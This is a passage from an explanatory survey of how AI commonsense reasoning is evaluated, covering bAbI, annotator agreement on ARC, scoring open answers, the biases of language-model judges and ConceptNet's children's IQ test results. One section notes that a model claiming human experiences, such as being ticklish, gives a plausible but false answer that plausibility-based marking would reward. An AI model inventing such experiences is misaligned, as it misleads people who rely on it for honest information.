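Other researchers chose the skills first and then made questions for each. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015), from Facebook AI Research, argues that exam questions like Aristo's need too many skills at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill a system lacks. The team's question set, bAbI, has 20 types of task, each meant to test one skill in the simplest possible way. The researchers took the idea from software testing, where programmers check each small part of a program separately before they test combinations.

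A simulator generates the questions. It runs commands such as "joe go playground" and "joe get football" in a small world, typically with four characters, six places and three objects. It then turns the commands into sentences, using some synonyms for variety, and adds a question such as "Where is the football?" It can also supply the correct answer because it tracks everything in the world.

The team controls which skill each task tests by limiting the commands and facts it uses. In the easiest task, one sentence contains the answer (Mary travelled to the office, so she is in the office). The next task requires two sentences (John is in the playground, and he picked up the football). Other tasks test counting, negation, the order of events, relative size and finding a route. One tests simple deduction (sheep are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a sheep), and another tests motives (John went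 to the kitchen because he was hungry). The counting task includes the question about how many objects Daniel is holding, which Aristo nearly always got wrong.

For each task, Weston and colleagues used 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing. They set the pass mark at 95 per cent, a figure they called arbitrary. Their best system was an extended memory network, a program that picks out relevant sentences from a story and then chooses an answer. It passed 16 of the 20 tasks, but scored 85 per cent on counting, 65 per cent on relative position and 36 per cent on finding a route. The training data helped it by marking which sentences were relevant.

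Narrow tasks are most useful when a system fails unexpectedly. The original memory network correctly answered every question about where somebody was, but only 47 per cent of those about whether somebody was in a particular place. The team traced this to the network's scoring formula, which could not relate the question, the relevant sentence and the word "yes" or "no" all at once. A version with a different formula scored 100 per cent. A low score on BrainPlay would not have revealed this fault. People labelling questions for children would not have thought of it either, since a child who can say where John is can also say whether he is in the playground.

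The drawback is that bAbI requires very little common sense. It has a vocabulary of about 150 words, and the stories and training questions are supposed to supply everything a system needs. The team also released a version with shuffled words that no person could read, and expected a good learning program to do about as well on it as on the original. Doing well on that version can't depend on prior knowledge about sheep or kitchens. BrainPlay questions mostly do depend on that sort of knowledge, and they don't supply it.

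Weston and colleagues claimed that a system failing one of the 20 tasks would probably also fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. The yes-no result is a partial exception, since the network failed because of the form of the answer. They did not claim that a system passing all 20 would be close to full reasoning.

### Whether annotators agree

Questions written for people aren't labelled with the skills they test, so someone has to judge what each one requires. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) measured how well such judgements agree on the Challenge Set of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The paper that introduced ARC, *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), had already outlined some types of knowledge and reasoning, but without clear definitions.

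Boratko and colleagues defined seven types of knowledge, such as basic facts, causes and purpose. They also defined nine types of reasoning, including comparison, analogy and multihop reasoning, which combines two or more separate facts. Ten annotators labelled 192 questions, with at least three annotators labelling each one. They could give a question several labels, in order of importance.

For 64 of the 192 questions, everyone who annotated the question put the same type of knowledge first. They all put the same type of reasoning first for only 27 questions, and for 54, no type of reasoning was the first choice of a majority.

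Boratko and colleagues summarised this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance. They reported 0.342 for knowledge and −0.683 for reasoning, and repeated both figures in a companion paper, *An Interface for Annotating Science Questions* (2018). The reasoning figure must be a mistake, because kappa can't go below −0.5 with three annotators. Recalculating it from the counts in their table gives about 0.21, and the same calculation reproduces their knowledge figure exactly. So the annotators agreed about reasoning only a little more often than chance would predict.

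The researchers suspected that annotators were choosing the same labels but ranking them differently. That may explain part of the disagreement, although the annotators' full rankings also differed much more for reasoning than for knowledge. Mueller and Minsky did not rank their labels, so differences in ranking would not affect BrainPlay. But its questions are more open than exam questions, and there is little reason to expect its reasoning labels to be much more reliable. *mSCoRe* (2025), a multilingual commonsense benchmark, acknowledges that there is still no agreed list of human reasoning skills.

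Broad subject labels seem easier to agree on. *WinoWhat* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort Winogrande sentences by whether they need physical, social, numerical, temporal or spatial knowledge. For 100 sentences that were also labelled by hand, agreement between the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.64. This isn't directly comparable with the ARC figures, because it measures agreement between a model and people and uses a slightly different version of kappa.

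Reasoning labels are harder to assign partly because the reasoning a question needs depends on what the person answering already knows. Boratko and colleagues give the example of a question about how giant redwoods change energy from one form to another. A pupil who has read that trees turn solar energy into chemical energy only has to match that sentence to an answer option, while one who has read that plants do this must also work out that redwoods, being trees, are plants. The instructions therefore told annotators to imagine a competent student with access to Wikipedia, so that they would all assume the same knowledge.

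The question about watches on ankles is labelled "3D simulation", but the label describes only how a person would probably answer it. A language model has usually been trained on far more text than Wikipedia contains, so it may answer the question by something closer to retrieval.

Some researchers have therefore looked at the solver as well as the question. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to label written reasoning with 28 elements of thought. These labels are better evidence of how a particular answer came about, although a model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. *BrainBench* (2026) sorts its 100 commonsense questions into 20 categories, each built around a tempting shortcut that leads models to a wrong answer. These categories are more useful for finding faults in a model than labels based on children's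 thinking, but they may become outdated quickly as models improve.

### Rating how much a question demands

Forcing an annotator to choose between "reason" and "comparative", or to pick the kind of thinking that matters most, loses information. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* by rating every question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand up to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning, and mind modelling, which is close to theory of mind. Five cover knowledge, and two rate how unusual the question is and how long it takes. The unusualness rating helps somewhat with the ankle-watch problem, because it flags questions that a model may have seen before.

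The team wrote a description of each level and had GPT-4o use the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They also used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. The pants-pocket question would probably get a low rating for spatial and physical reasoning and zero for most kinds of specialist knowledge, and nobody would have to decide whether it is really a comparison.

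To check the ratings, five people rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people rating each question. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement, and no scale fell below 0.70. That looks much better than the ARC result, but the index is different, and Zhou and colleagues note in their 2025 preprint that the five raters were members of the research team. The raters also had an easier task, because it is simpler to say how much logic a question needs than whether logic matters more than eight other things.

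None of the 18 scales is for common sense, so they cannot give a model a single rating for it. One is called "customary everyday knowledge", but according to the preprint it covers things like athletes and local traditions. Knowing that soup needs a spoon, not a knife, is common sense, and the researchers leave it to the other scales. This fits Davis's view that common sense draws on many kinds of knowledge at once.

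The levels are hard to apply to children's questions. The preprint gives a rule of thumb that about one person in ten can answer a level 2 question, one in a hundred a level 3 question and one in a thousand a level 4 question. A question that nearly every child can answer should then be at level 1 or below. But the preprint also suggests that a well-known test of false beliefs, which most five-year-olds pass, may be at level 4 for mind modelling. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The rating makes sense as a judgement that the task needs a sophisticated ability, but not as an estimate of how few people can do it, and many other children's questions have the same mismatch.

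Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to existing benchmarks and found that most questions need no mind modelling and no spatial or physical reasoning. Mueller and Minsky gave the interpersonal-relations label to 11 per cent of the BrainPlay questions and the 3D-simulation label to 8 per cent. A second annotator would surely change some of those labels, but BrainPlay seems to include kinds of question that AI benchmarks have mostly left out.

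## Scoring answers that have no single key

Researchers can label a question "planning" or "simulation" according to what it might test, but somebody still has to decide whether an answer is right. Mueller and Minsky sorted the 244 BrainPlay questions by how easy the answers would be to mark. They thought 54 questions (22 per cent), such as which season you usually wear sunglasses in, had exactly one correct answer. Another 49 (20 per cent) had a few short answers. They concluded that a computer could mark these 103 questions from an answer key.

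Of the other 141 questions, 59 have many short answers ("Where can you find spiders?") and 46 depend on the answerer's experience. Another 22 are open questions, such as what you and a talking pet would talk about, which have many possible and often long answers. Nine are debatable, and five require an action, such as singing part of a song.

Even the figure of 103 seems too high. The meaning of "on cloud nine" counts as having exactly one answer, but there are dozens of ways to say "very happy". The question about animals that hatch from eggs counts as having a few answers, although thousands of species hatch from eggs. Offering choices doesn't always help either. Mueller and Minsky called "Is it harder to ride a bike or to run fast?" debatable, although it has only two options.

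Mueller and Minsky wanted human judges to score answers to the 141 questions. A key can only list answers that people have already thought of, and they hoped systems would come up with new ones. They accepted that human judging takes longer, but thought it was the best method available. Judges would assess personal answers for plausibility, as in the Turing test, and would watch a simulated body perform the actions. Correct answers to harder questions would earn more points. However, they gave no marking instructions.

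### One question, marked several ways

"Name three uses for bells" is one of the BrainPlay questions. Suppose three children reply as follows:

- Ana: "Doorbells, church, and so you can hear where the cat is."
- Ben: "Telling the time on a ship, warning boats about rocks, and scaring birds off fruit."
- Cal: "Church, weddings and funerals."

Most adults would accept Ana's and Ben's replies. They might argue about Cal's, since one bell in one tower could do all three jobs.

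A test maker might turn this into a multiple-choice question by asking whether people use a bell to announce a visitor, cut bread, glue paper or keep soup warm. All three children would get it right, but nobody would find out whether they could think of a use themselves. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They gave a model mathematics problems with and without options, using problems for which a program can reliably check free answers. The two sets of marks agreed at only 0.26 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa. In 85 per cent of the mismatches, the model was right with the options and wrong without them.

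A small model trained on the answer options alone scored 87 per cent on HellaSwag and 93 per cent on GoldenSwag, so cleaning up HellaSwag to make GoldenSwag had not removed the clues in the options.

With exact matching, a computer marks a free answer correct only if it is identical to one on a list. If the list has "doorbell" and "church", Ana gets one mark out of three. She loses one mark for writing the plural and another because nobody would have put the cat on the list in her exact words. Ben probably gets nothing.

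*ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured this kind of error on questions modelled on the American game show *Family Feud*. Checked against marking by hand, exact matching never accepted a wrong answer, but it recognised only 47 per cent of the right ones. Adding synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, raised this to 58 per cent with almost no false matches. Using the early language model RoBERTa to compare meanings raised the figure to 66 per cent, but about a quarter of its matches were wrong.

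ProtoQA also allows several right answers to a question. The team put each question to 100 crowdworkers in the United States, and experts grouped replies that meant roughly the same thing into clusters. When asked what people usually do before leaving for work, 43 workers mentioned showering or cleaning and 30 mentioned breakfast. A system gives a ranked list of answers and earns one point for each worker in a cluster it matches, but it can count each cluster only once. Its score is its points as a percentage of the maximum possible with that many answers.

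Suppose 30 out of 100 people say bells are for schools, 25 say churches, 20 say doors, 8 say pets' collars, and the rest give scattered answers. Three answers can then earn at most 75 points. Ana earns 53 points, or 71 per cent of the maximum. Cal earns 25 points, or 33 per cent, if weddings and funerals fall into the church cluster. Ben earns no points, although his reply isn't wrong. The method rewards typical answers, so it suits a game show better than a column meant to get children thinking.

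The matching method also made a large difference to the ProtoQA scores. When allowed one answer, a system that searched Reddit posts scored 3 per cent with WordNet matching and 49 per cent with RoBERTa matching. People's scores rose only from 78 to 81 per cent. These systems are long out of date, but the example shows that generous marking can make a weak system look much better than it is.

*Every Answer Matters* (Cheng, Boratko and colleagues, 2024) scores the whole distribution of answers. People usually boil water to cook or make tea, but where clean water is scarce they may do it to kill germs. Cheng's group wanted a system to produce all of these reasons and reflect roughly how common each one is. They collected 100 human answers to each of 101 questions, sampled many answers from each model, and compared the two distributions using Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each cluster of similar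 answers, this divides people's share by the model's share, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies it by people's share. The results are then added up. The total is 0 if the distributions are identical. If people split evenly between two uses for bells but a model gives one 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the total is about 0.51.

GPT-4 scored 0.66 on the test questions, while a fresh group of people scored 0.06. On the ProtoQA questions, the fully automatic version of the new measure had a correlation of about 0.67 with hand marking, compared with about 0.19 for ProtoQA's own score. However, the hand marking applied the same divergence formula to answers that people had sorted, so the comparison favoured the new measure.

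A bigger problem is that this method requires one model to answer like a crowd. A child who always says "church" is not wrong, and a model may be able to list many uses for bells but keep giving the one it ranks highest. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) sampled 50 replies per question from each of a range of models and found that a model's replies to the same open question were usually very similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) argue that much of this similarity arises because the replies answer the same question, although some remains after allowing for that.

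A written rubric avoids the need to list every acceptable answer. For the bells question, it could require that the reply give three uses, that people really use bells for each, and that the three uses be different. Ben passes under this rubric. Cal's result depends on what "different" means, but the rubric's author can define that once for all markers, much as the scoring guide for the Wechsler tests does for psychologists. The rubric can be applied by a person or by a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers.

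The table shows how the three replies would probably fare. The results for human and model judges are guesses based on how such judges usually behave.

| Method | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Right | Right | Right |
| Exact matching | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Clusters | 71% | 0% | 33% |
| Rubric | Pass | Pass | Depends on "different" |
| Human judge, no rubric | Pass | Pass | Judges disagree |
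| Model judge, no key | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |
| Model judge, short key | Probably pass | May fail | May fail |

### How well model judges agree with people

A few people could mark one system's answers to 244 questions in a day or two. Comparing twenty systems, with several attempts each, would take them weeks, so researchers now mostly use AI models to mark the answers.

These judges do best when they are given the right answer. On the mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3's agreement with correct marking, measured by Scott's pi, was 0.72 when it judged without a key and 0.98 when it only had to decide whether an answer matched the official one. A far smaller model with the key reached 0.97. On two sets of difficult exam questions, recent models with a key agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. But for this comparison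 the researchers kept only questions that had a single correct answer and made sense without the answer options, which removed more than half of them. So the result applies to the sunglasses question but not to the one about bells.

Model judges without a key tend to be too lenient. In the same study, over 80 per cent of the errors by leading models acting as judges were wrong answers that they marked right. With a key, judges can be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge with people on answers to questions about legislation. They agreed on 88 per cent of the answers, but the judge failed 15 per cent of those that people had passed, sometimes because a correct answer lacked detail. It passed only 3 per cent of those that people had failed. Such strictness would be a problem for children's questions, where a good answer may be a single word, though the problem need not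 be large. An audit of the model judge in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of elementary tasks by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), flagged only 3 per cent of the answers marked wrong as possibly right.

Agreement is lower when the judge must choose the better of two replies. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 21 model judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences between chatbot replies, the judges agreed with people 79 to 85 per cent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

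Much of the gap between the agreement percentages and the kappa figures probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the percentages leave out and the kappa figures apparently include. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 if each of two replies wins about half the time. On JudgeBench, where one reply is objectively correct, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.88 and the worst 0.27.

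Yes-or-no questions about a single reply also seem to work fairly well. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge and six people decided whether replies showed a particular kind of undesirable behaviour. The model agreed with the people 87 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, about as well as the people agreed with each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that checklists of yes-or-no items have raised agreement in earlier work, and that model graders of essays penalise minor errors that people let pass.

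Model judges have other known biases:

- **Position.** The most biased judge in Norman's study, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position so strongly that it chose the reply there about 69 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such bias. Researchers can avoid the problem by marking each reply separately, which they would do with BrainPlay anyway.
- **Length.** Studies from 2023 found that judges preferred longer replies. All 21 of Norman's judges showed almost no such preference, at least with the one set of instructions he and his colleagues used.
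- **Their own writing.** Judges can recognise text they have written and tend to favour it, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports from earlier research. Chandak's group saw no sign of this when the judge had a reference answer.
- **Citations.** According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges may prefer answers with citations even if the citations are invented.

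Running the judge twice doesn't reveal these biases. Two of Norman's judges, including Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts each time and still had a strong position bias. Using several judges may help more. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen found that individual model judges were unreliable on everyday dialogue, but that a combination of several signals tracked human ratings about 30 per cent better (*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, 2026).

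### When people disagree

All these studies treat people's verdicts as the standard, although people don't always agree. Agreement was high in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine people rated 300 replies and the average correlation between two raters was 0.97. The researchers could therefore rule out human inconsistency as the main reason their two model judges differed from the human raters.

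In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 open replies on a five-point scale for how far each endorsed a restriction on rights. They gave the same rating only 56 per cent of the time, but their ratings were within one point of each other 95 per cent of the time, so most of their disagreements were small. GPT-4.1 matched one student on 80 per cent of the replies and the other on 62 per cent. A judge can't be expected to match both students on every reply when they differ on nearly half.

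People also disagree about when to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers and agreed only moderately. In 63 per cent of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68. In pilot studies by Subasic and colleagues, people could say whether a reply was reasonable but had trouble ranking one reasonable reply above another. A BrainPlay marker would therefore do better to ask "Are these three different uses?" than "How good is this answer out of five?"

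Other disagreements are about common sense itself, and a better form won't remove them. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* used ratings from 2,046 people on 4,407 statements. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", only 12 agreed with it.

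The researchers scored each statement on how widely people shared it and how well they predicted each other's views. When they split the people into two random halves, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60. Some of the mismatch is noise, because each half had only about a dozen ratings per statement. The collection also includes sayings and opinions, which invite more disagreement than questions about keys or spiders. But the researchers also cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers in commonsense benchmarks.

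One proposal is to score a system by how often it agrees with the majority and how often it correctly predicts what the majority thinks. This needs no answer key, and researchers can score people the same way. By this measure, 25 of the 35 models tested, most of them now old, were below the human median. The drawback is that a system loses marks for being right when most people are wrong.

People agreed more about facts than about opinions, and more about the physical world than about social life. Many BrainPlay questions are about caring or friendship, such as how a friend who lied to you could regain your trust. One family might expect an apology and another practical amends. Model judges are less reliable when people disagree in this way. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each reply or pair of replies, and found that model scores matched the human ratings less well when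 people's preferences differed. For such questions, reporting the share of human judges who accepted a reply would be more informative than forcing a single verdict.

### Asking a machine whether it is ticklish

Judges also need a rule for personal questions such as "Are you ticklish?" Mueller and Minsky kept these partly because they expected AI systems to have experiences of their own, and partly because they thought the questions test general concepts. Answering "Have you ever been so busy that you forgot to eat a meal?" requires knowing what being busy is and how a person can forget a goal.

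A language model that only reads and writes text cannot be tickled and has never missed a meal, but it has learned from a great deal of writing by people who have experienced both. If it is asked whether it is ticklish and replies "Yes, especially on my feet", the answer is plausible but false. A judge who follows Mueller and Minsky's instruction to mark for plausibility would have to give that answer full marks, and could reward models for inventing human experiences. The Turing test asks a machine to pass as human, but a system that people rely on for information should not be encouraged to do so.

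A fairer rubric would mark honesty and understanding separately. The model could earn one mark for saying it has no body and so can't be ticklish. It could earn another for showing it knows what "ticklish" means, for example by explaining that a light touch makes some people laugh and squirm, and that it is hard to tickle yourself. An answer of just "I'm an AI, so no" would get only the first mark.

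This still isn't quite fair, because a child gets full marks for "yes" without explaining anything. To compare a child and a model, a researcher could ask both why Mia giggles and pulls her foot away when her brother touches it with a feather. That question tests the concept but not memory of one's own life.

Some personal questions suit machines better. A system that keeps a record of its conversations could try to name everyone it has talked with today, and a researcher could check its answer against that record. A model can also say whether it would rather receive a phone call or a letter and give sensible reasons, but a judge can't easily tell whether it has a preference.

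### The generalisations nobody seems to have scored

No one appears to have published an attempt to score the generalisations that Mueller and Minsky also required. For the question about animals that hatch from eggs, their sample generalisation is that animals with feathers do.

Generalisations would need their own rubric for judging whether an answer is both true and general. "Ducks hatch from eggs" is too specific, and "animals hatch from eggs" is often false. Other cases are less clear. One BrainPlay question is how to work out the height of a ceiling in a room with a staircase to the next floor. Mueller and Minsky's answer is to multiply the height of one step by the number of steps. Strictly, this gives the height of the floor above, which is higher than the ceiling by the thickness of the floor. The method is still useful to learn, so a judge would have to decide how exact a rule must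 be.

It is also hard to show that a system has learned anything. A language model has almost certainly read that birds lay eggs, so its stating that rule proves little. A better test would use a rule the system did not already know, then compare how two identical systems, only one of which has answered the first question, handle a later question that the rule helps with.

Nobody seems to have published a modern model's results on the BrainPlay questions either. A web search turned up only copies and summaries of Mueller and Minsky's paper. The evidence that today's models can answer most questions of this kind therefore comes from other benchmarks, most of which have answer keys.

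## Reading a machine's score against children's norms

Mueller and Minsky had no results from children to compare with a machine's. A commercial intelligence test comes with norms, so a researcher who gives it to a machine can work out how a child with the same score would rank. Ohlsson and colleagues did this with the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, third edition (WPPSI-III), which psychologists use with children aged four to seven. They gave it to ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts that MIT researchers had collected from volunteers on the web.

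### Five subtests and a database

A psychologist gives the test to one child at a time, and the child answers in their own words. The real questions are confidential, so the team published invented ones of the same type. The table shows one invented question for each verbal subtest, with ConceptNet's marks on the real test.

| Subtest | Invented example | Points earned | Scaled score at age four |
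|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 20 | 13 |
| Similarities | Finish what I say. Pen and pencil are both ___. | 24 | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 20 | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 3 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 2 | 7 |

Vocabulary and Information mostly require a child to remember something. Similarities also requires finding what two things have in common. Each Word Reasoning item is a riddle with up to three clues (the one in the table describes a window), so the child has to combine them and choose among several guesses. Comprehension consists mainly of "why" questions that require an explanation, and psychologists sometimes describe it as a test of common sense.

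ConceptNet stores each fact as two concepts joined by one of about twenty relations, as in "fawn IsA deer". The team queried it through AnalogySpace, a compressed version that keeps the 22,000 or so best-supported concepts out of 275,000. The uncompressed version is like a table with a row for each concept and a column for each feature a concept might have. "Steering wheel" might have +1 under "is round" and −1 under "is alive", and most of its other cells would be empty. AnalogySpace approximates this table using only its strongest patterns, and the team kept 500 of them. Concepts with similar entries get similar rows in the approximation, so the system can predict facts that nobody typed in.

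ConceptNet could not take the test by itself, so the team wrote nearly 500 lines of code to turn each type of question into a query. They describe how the program handled "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?":

1. It checked whether the question asked for a colour or a number, since those had their own routines. This one didn't.
2. It recognised a "why" question and removed the opening words, which left "put on sunscreen in summer".
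3. ConceptNet's language tools turned this phrase into four concepts: "put", "sunscreen", "put sunscreen" and "summer".
4. The program dropped "put" and "sunscreen", because "put sunscreen" already contained them.
5. AnalogySpace scored possible answers by how strongly they were associated with the two remaining concepts.
6. The program kept only answers with one of seven relations that suit a "why" question, such as Causes or UsedFor, and returned the one with the highest score. This was "UsedFor box".

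The program looks for facts associated with the words in a question, never for an explanation. Sometimes that is enough to answer correctly. When asked why we have refrigerators in our kitchens, it answered "UsedFor store food", and when asked why we shower, it answered "Causes become clean". But when asked why it is bad to put a knife in your mouth, it answered "UsedFor cut", which is true of knives but doesn't mention the danger.

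Small programming choices changed the answers a good deal. Without step 4, the top answer to why people shake hands was "epileptic fit". With it, the answers were "thank", "flirt" and "meet friend". But the same step changed the answer to where to find a teacher from "school" to "band". The team was pleased when the program said the sky was blue, until they noticed that it answered "blue" to almost every colour question, including the colour of snow. They then wrote a special routine for colours. The score therefore depends on both ConceptNet and the team's code. Newell had wanted a single program that could accept the instructions for each part of a test, but here the programmers handled the instructions themselves.

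### From points to an IQ

Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the answers using the publisher's guide. Each answer earns 0 or 1 point, or up to 2 on some questions, and the points for each subtest add up to a raw score. The norm tables convert the raw score into a scaled score from 1 to 19 for a child of a given age. The average scaled score is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, so about two-thirds of children score between 7 and 13.

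ConceptNet earned 20 points on both Vocabulary and Information, but its scaled scores were 13 and 10 because 20 points is a good result for a four-year-old on Vocabulary and an average one on Information. On Comprehension, it earned two points and a scaled score of 7, which is higher than the scores of about one in six children. Children who have just turned four aren't good at explaining things either, so a machine that could explain almost nothing was only moderately below average.

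To get a verbal IQ, the psychologist adds three scaled scores and uses another table to convert the total to an IQ, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The three standard subtests are Information, Word Reasoning and Vocabulary. ConceptNet's scores of 10, 7 and 13 add up to 30, which gives an IQ of 100.

That result treats ConceptNet as a four-year-old. A database has no age, so the team also scored the same answers against the norms for older children, which gave an IQ of 88 at age five and 72 at age seven. About 97 per cent of seven-year-olds would score higher than 72.

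The choice of subtests matters as much as the choice of age. The test's rules let the examiner use other combinations, as long as they include at least two of the three standard subtests. With Similarities in place of Word Reasoning, ConceptNet moves from the 50th percentile of four-year-olds to the 79th, an IQ of about 112. With Comprehension in place of Vocabulary, it drops to the 21st, an IQ of about 88. Swapping subtests makes little difference for a child who does about equally well on all of them, but it could move ConceptNet's IQ by 24 points.

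Even the score on a single subtest was unstable. An earlier release of ConceptNet scored 19 on Similarities, the highest possible scaled score. After a minor update that added about 5 per cent more concepts, the score fell to 13. The newer version still had good answers but often didn't rank them first. When the team gave it credit for the best of its top five answers, the score returned to 19. The drop was two standard deviations, and learning some new words would be unlikely to lower a child's score that much.

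A pilot study shows why the norms are useful despite these problems. In *An Approach to Evaluate AI Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2012) gave ConceptNet 75 questions of their own. It earned only 50 per cent of the marks on Vocabulary. This seemed disappointing, but the words included "democracy" and "truth", and nobody knew how many four-year-olds could define them. On the real test, which has norms, Vocabulary was one of ConceptNet's two best subtests.

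### "As smart as a four-year-old"

In July 2013, the researchers' university announced the results under two opposite headlines, UIC Today's *Computer smart as a 4-year-old* and *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*. Both versions described the system as about as smart as the average four-year-old. Sloan, the head of the university's computer science department, said in the press release (reprinted by Neuroscience News) that such uneven scores in a child might be a symptom of something wrong. He added that AI was still very far from answering Comprehension questions as well as an eight-year-old.

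Many news outlets repeated the comparison. TheJournal.ie's *One of the world's most advanced computers* reported that the machine was "only" as smart as a four-year-old. Gizmodo's *No, we didn't just create an AI* was a rebuttal by a journalist who had dismissed the press release as nonsense on seeing its title. Physics Today's *Computer at MIT matches verbal reasoning ability of a 4-year-old* (2013) more carefully limited the claim to verbal ability. But the word "reasoning" was unfortunate, since Word Reasoning was one of the two subtests on which ConceptNet scored below average.

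The Independent's *AI system found to be as clever as a young child*, a report on the later full paper, included the scientists' warning against treating the system as equivalent to a four-year-old. It also claimed that ConceptNet's language tools let the system understand words "in the same way that humans do". But when the team asked what a saw is used for, the tools parsed "saw" as the past tense of "see", and the program answered that an eye is used to see.

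Ohlsson and colleagues had encouraged the comparison with two short reports in 2013 called *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*. In the full paper, though, they wrote that the large differences between subtests, and ordinary common sense, strongly suggested that the results did not show ConceptNet to have a four-year-old's verbal abilities.

ConceptNet's wrong answers are a good reason to take the denial seriously. In one invented riddle, the clues were that the animal has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa, and is a big yellowish-brown cat. After all three clues, ConceptNet's top five answers were "dog", "farm", "creature", "home" and "cat". A child who didn't know about lions might say "tiger", but wouldn't say "farm" when the clues are about an animal, or "dog" after hearing that it is a cat. Both "tiger" and "dog" would earn no points, so the IQ can't reflect how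 ConceptNet's mistakes differ from a child's.

Some correct answers were also unlike a child's. In the pilot study, ConceptNet sometimes treated a dog as a "mammal", where a four-year-old would say "animal". Ohlsson and colleagues accepted that the answer was correct, but pointed out that it was no evidence of thinking like a child. They thought this mattered even if a useful system only needs to be correct, because people had cited childlike performance as a sign that a system was on the way to true intelligence.

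### Why the norms may not transfer

In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) argue more generally against reading a machine's IQ as one would a person's. They were replying to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who had challenged AI researchers to test their systems with human intelligence tests.

Their main example was an undergraduate project from 2003, a program of about 960 lines, including blank lines and comments, that had already passed some IQ tests. It tried a few number patterns, such as doubling or adding the previous two numbers, and used a list of 25,143 words to find missing prefixes and suffixes. For types of question it couldn't attempt, it got the score expected from guessing. According to Ohlsson and colleagues, it scored 100 or slightly more on nine of twelve tests.

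The program clearly isn't as intelligent as an average person. The tests came from books and websites, and Ohlsson's team doubted that all of them had proper norms. The program also couldn't answer a question like why people shake hands. So its success discredits number puzzles as a test for machines more than it discredits the Wechsler verbal subtests.

The objection to norms applies to the Wechsler tests too. A norm is informative because the people it covers are alike in many ways that the test doesn't check. Anyone who can define "house" can almost certainly also recognise one, walk into it and remember doing so. Machines need not be alike in these ways, because a programmer can give them almost any combination of abilities. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write that there is "no normative population of machines", and that one could build a machine that fails the easy questions and passes the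 hard ones.

Wechsler questions get progressively harder, and each subtest has a rule for stopping, such as after five wrong answers in a row. The rule saves time and spares the child, who would probably get the later questions wrong anyway. But questions that are harder for children may not be harder for a machine, which might fail five in a row and still get the sixth right.

Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, say that practice improves people's intelligence test scores only to a limited extent, whereas a programmer can build a system that does nothing but score well on the tests. They also ask what an IQ of 20 or 524 would mean for a machine, since either score would be abnormal for a person. They still think human tests are useful to AI researchers who interpret the scores cautiously, because the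 researchers can learn what a system would need in order to do better.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted to replace the norms with "universal" tests that would suit people, animals and machines. A question's difficulty would depend on a mathematical measure, such as the length of the shortest program that generates a sequence, rather than on how many people fail it. Hernández-Orallo had helped build an early test of this kind. But the undergraduate program scored slightly better than people on that test too, so defining difficulty mathematically had not solved the problem.

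Ohlsson's team claimed only that a children's IQ test is one objective way to evaluate and compare AI systems. They had also meant to test Cyc, another large commonsense database, but could get it to answer only a few of their practice questions, so they compared only two releases of ConceptNet. They pointed out that ConceptNet's creators had probably never had such questions in mind, whereas Evans had written ANALOGY specifically for its test. ConceptNet's score is therefore a fairer sample of what it could do than ANALOGY's.

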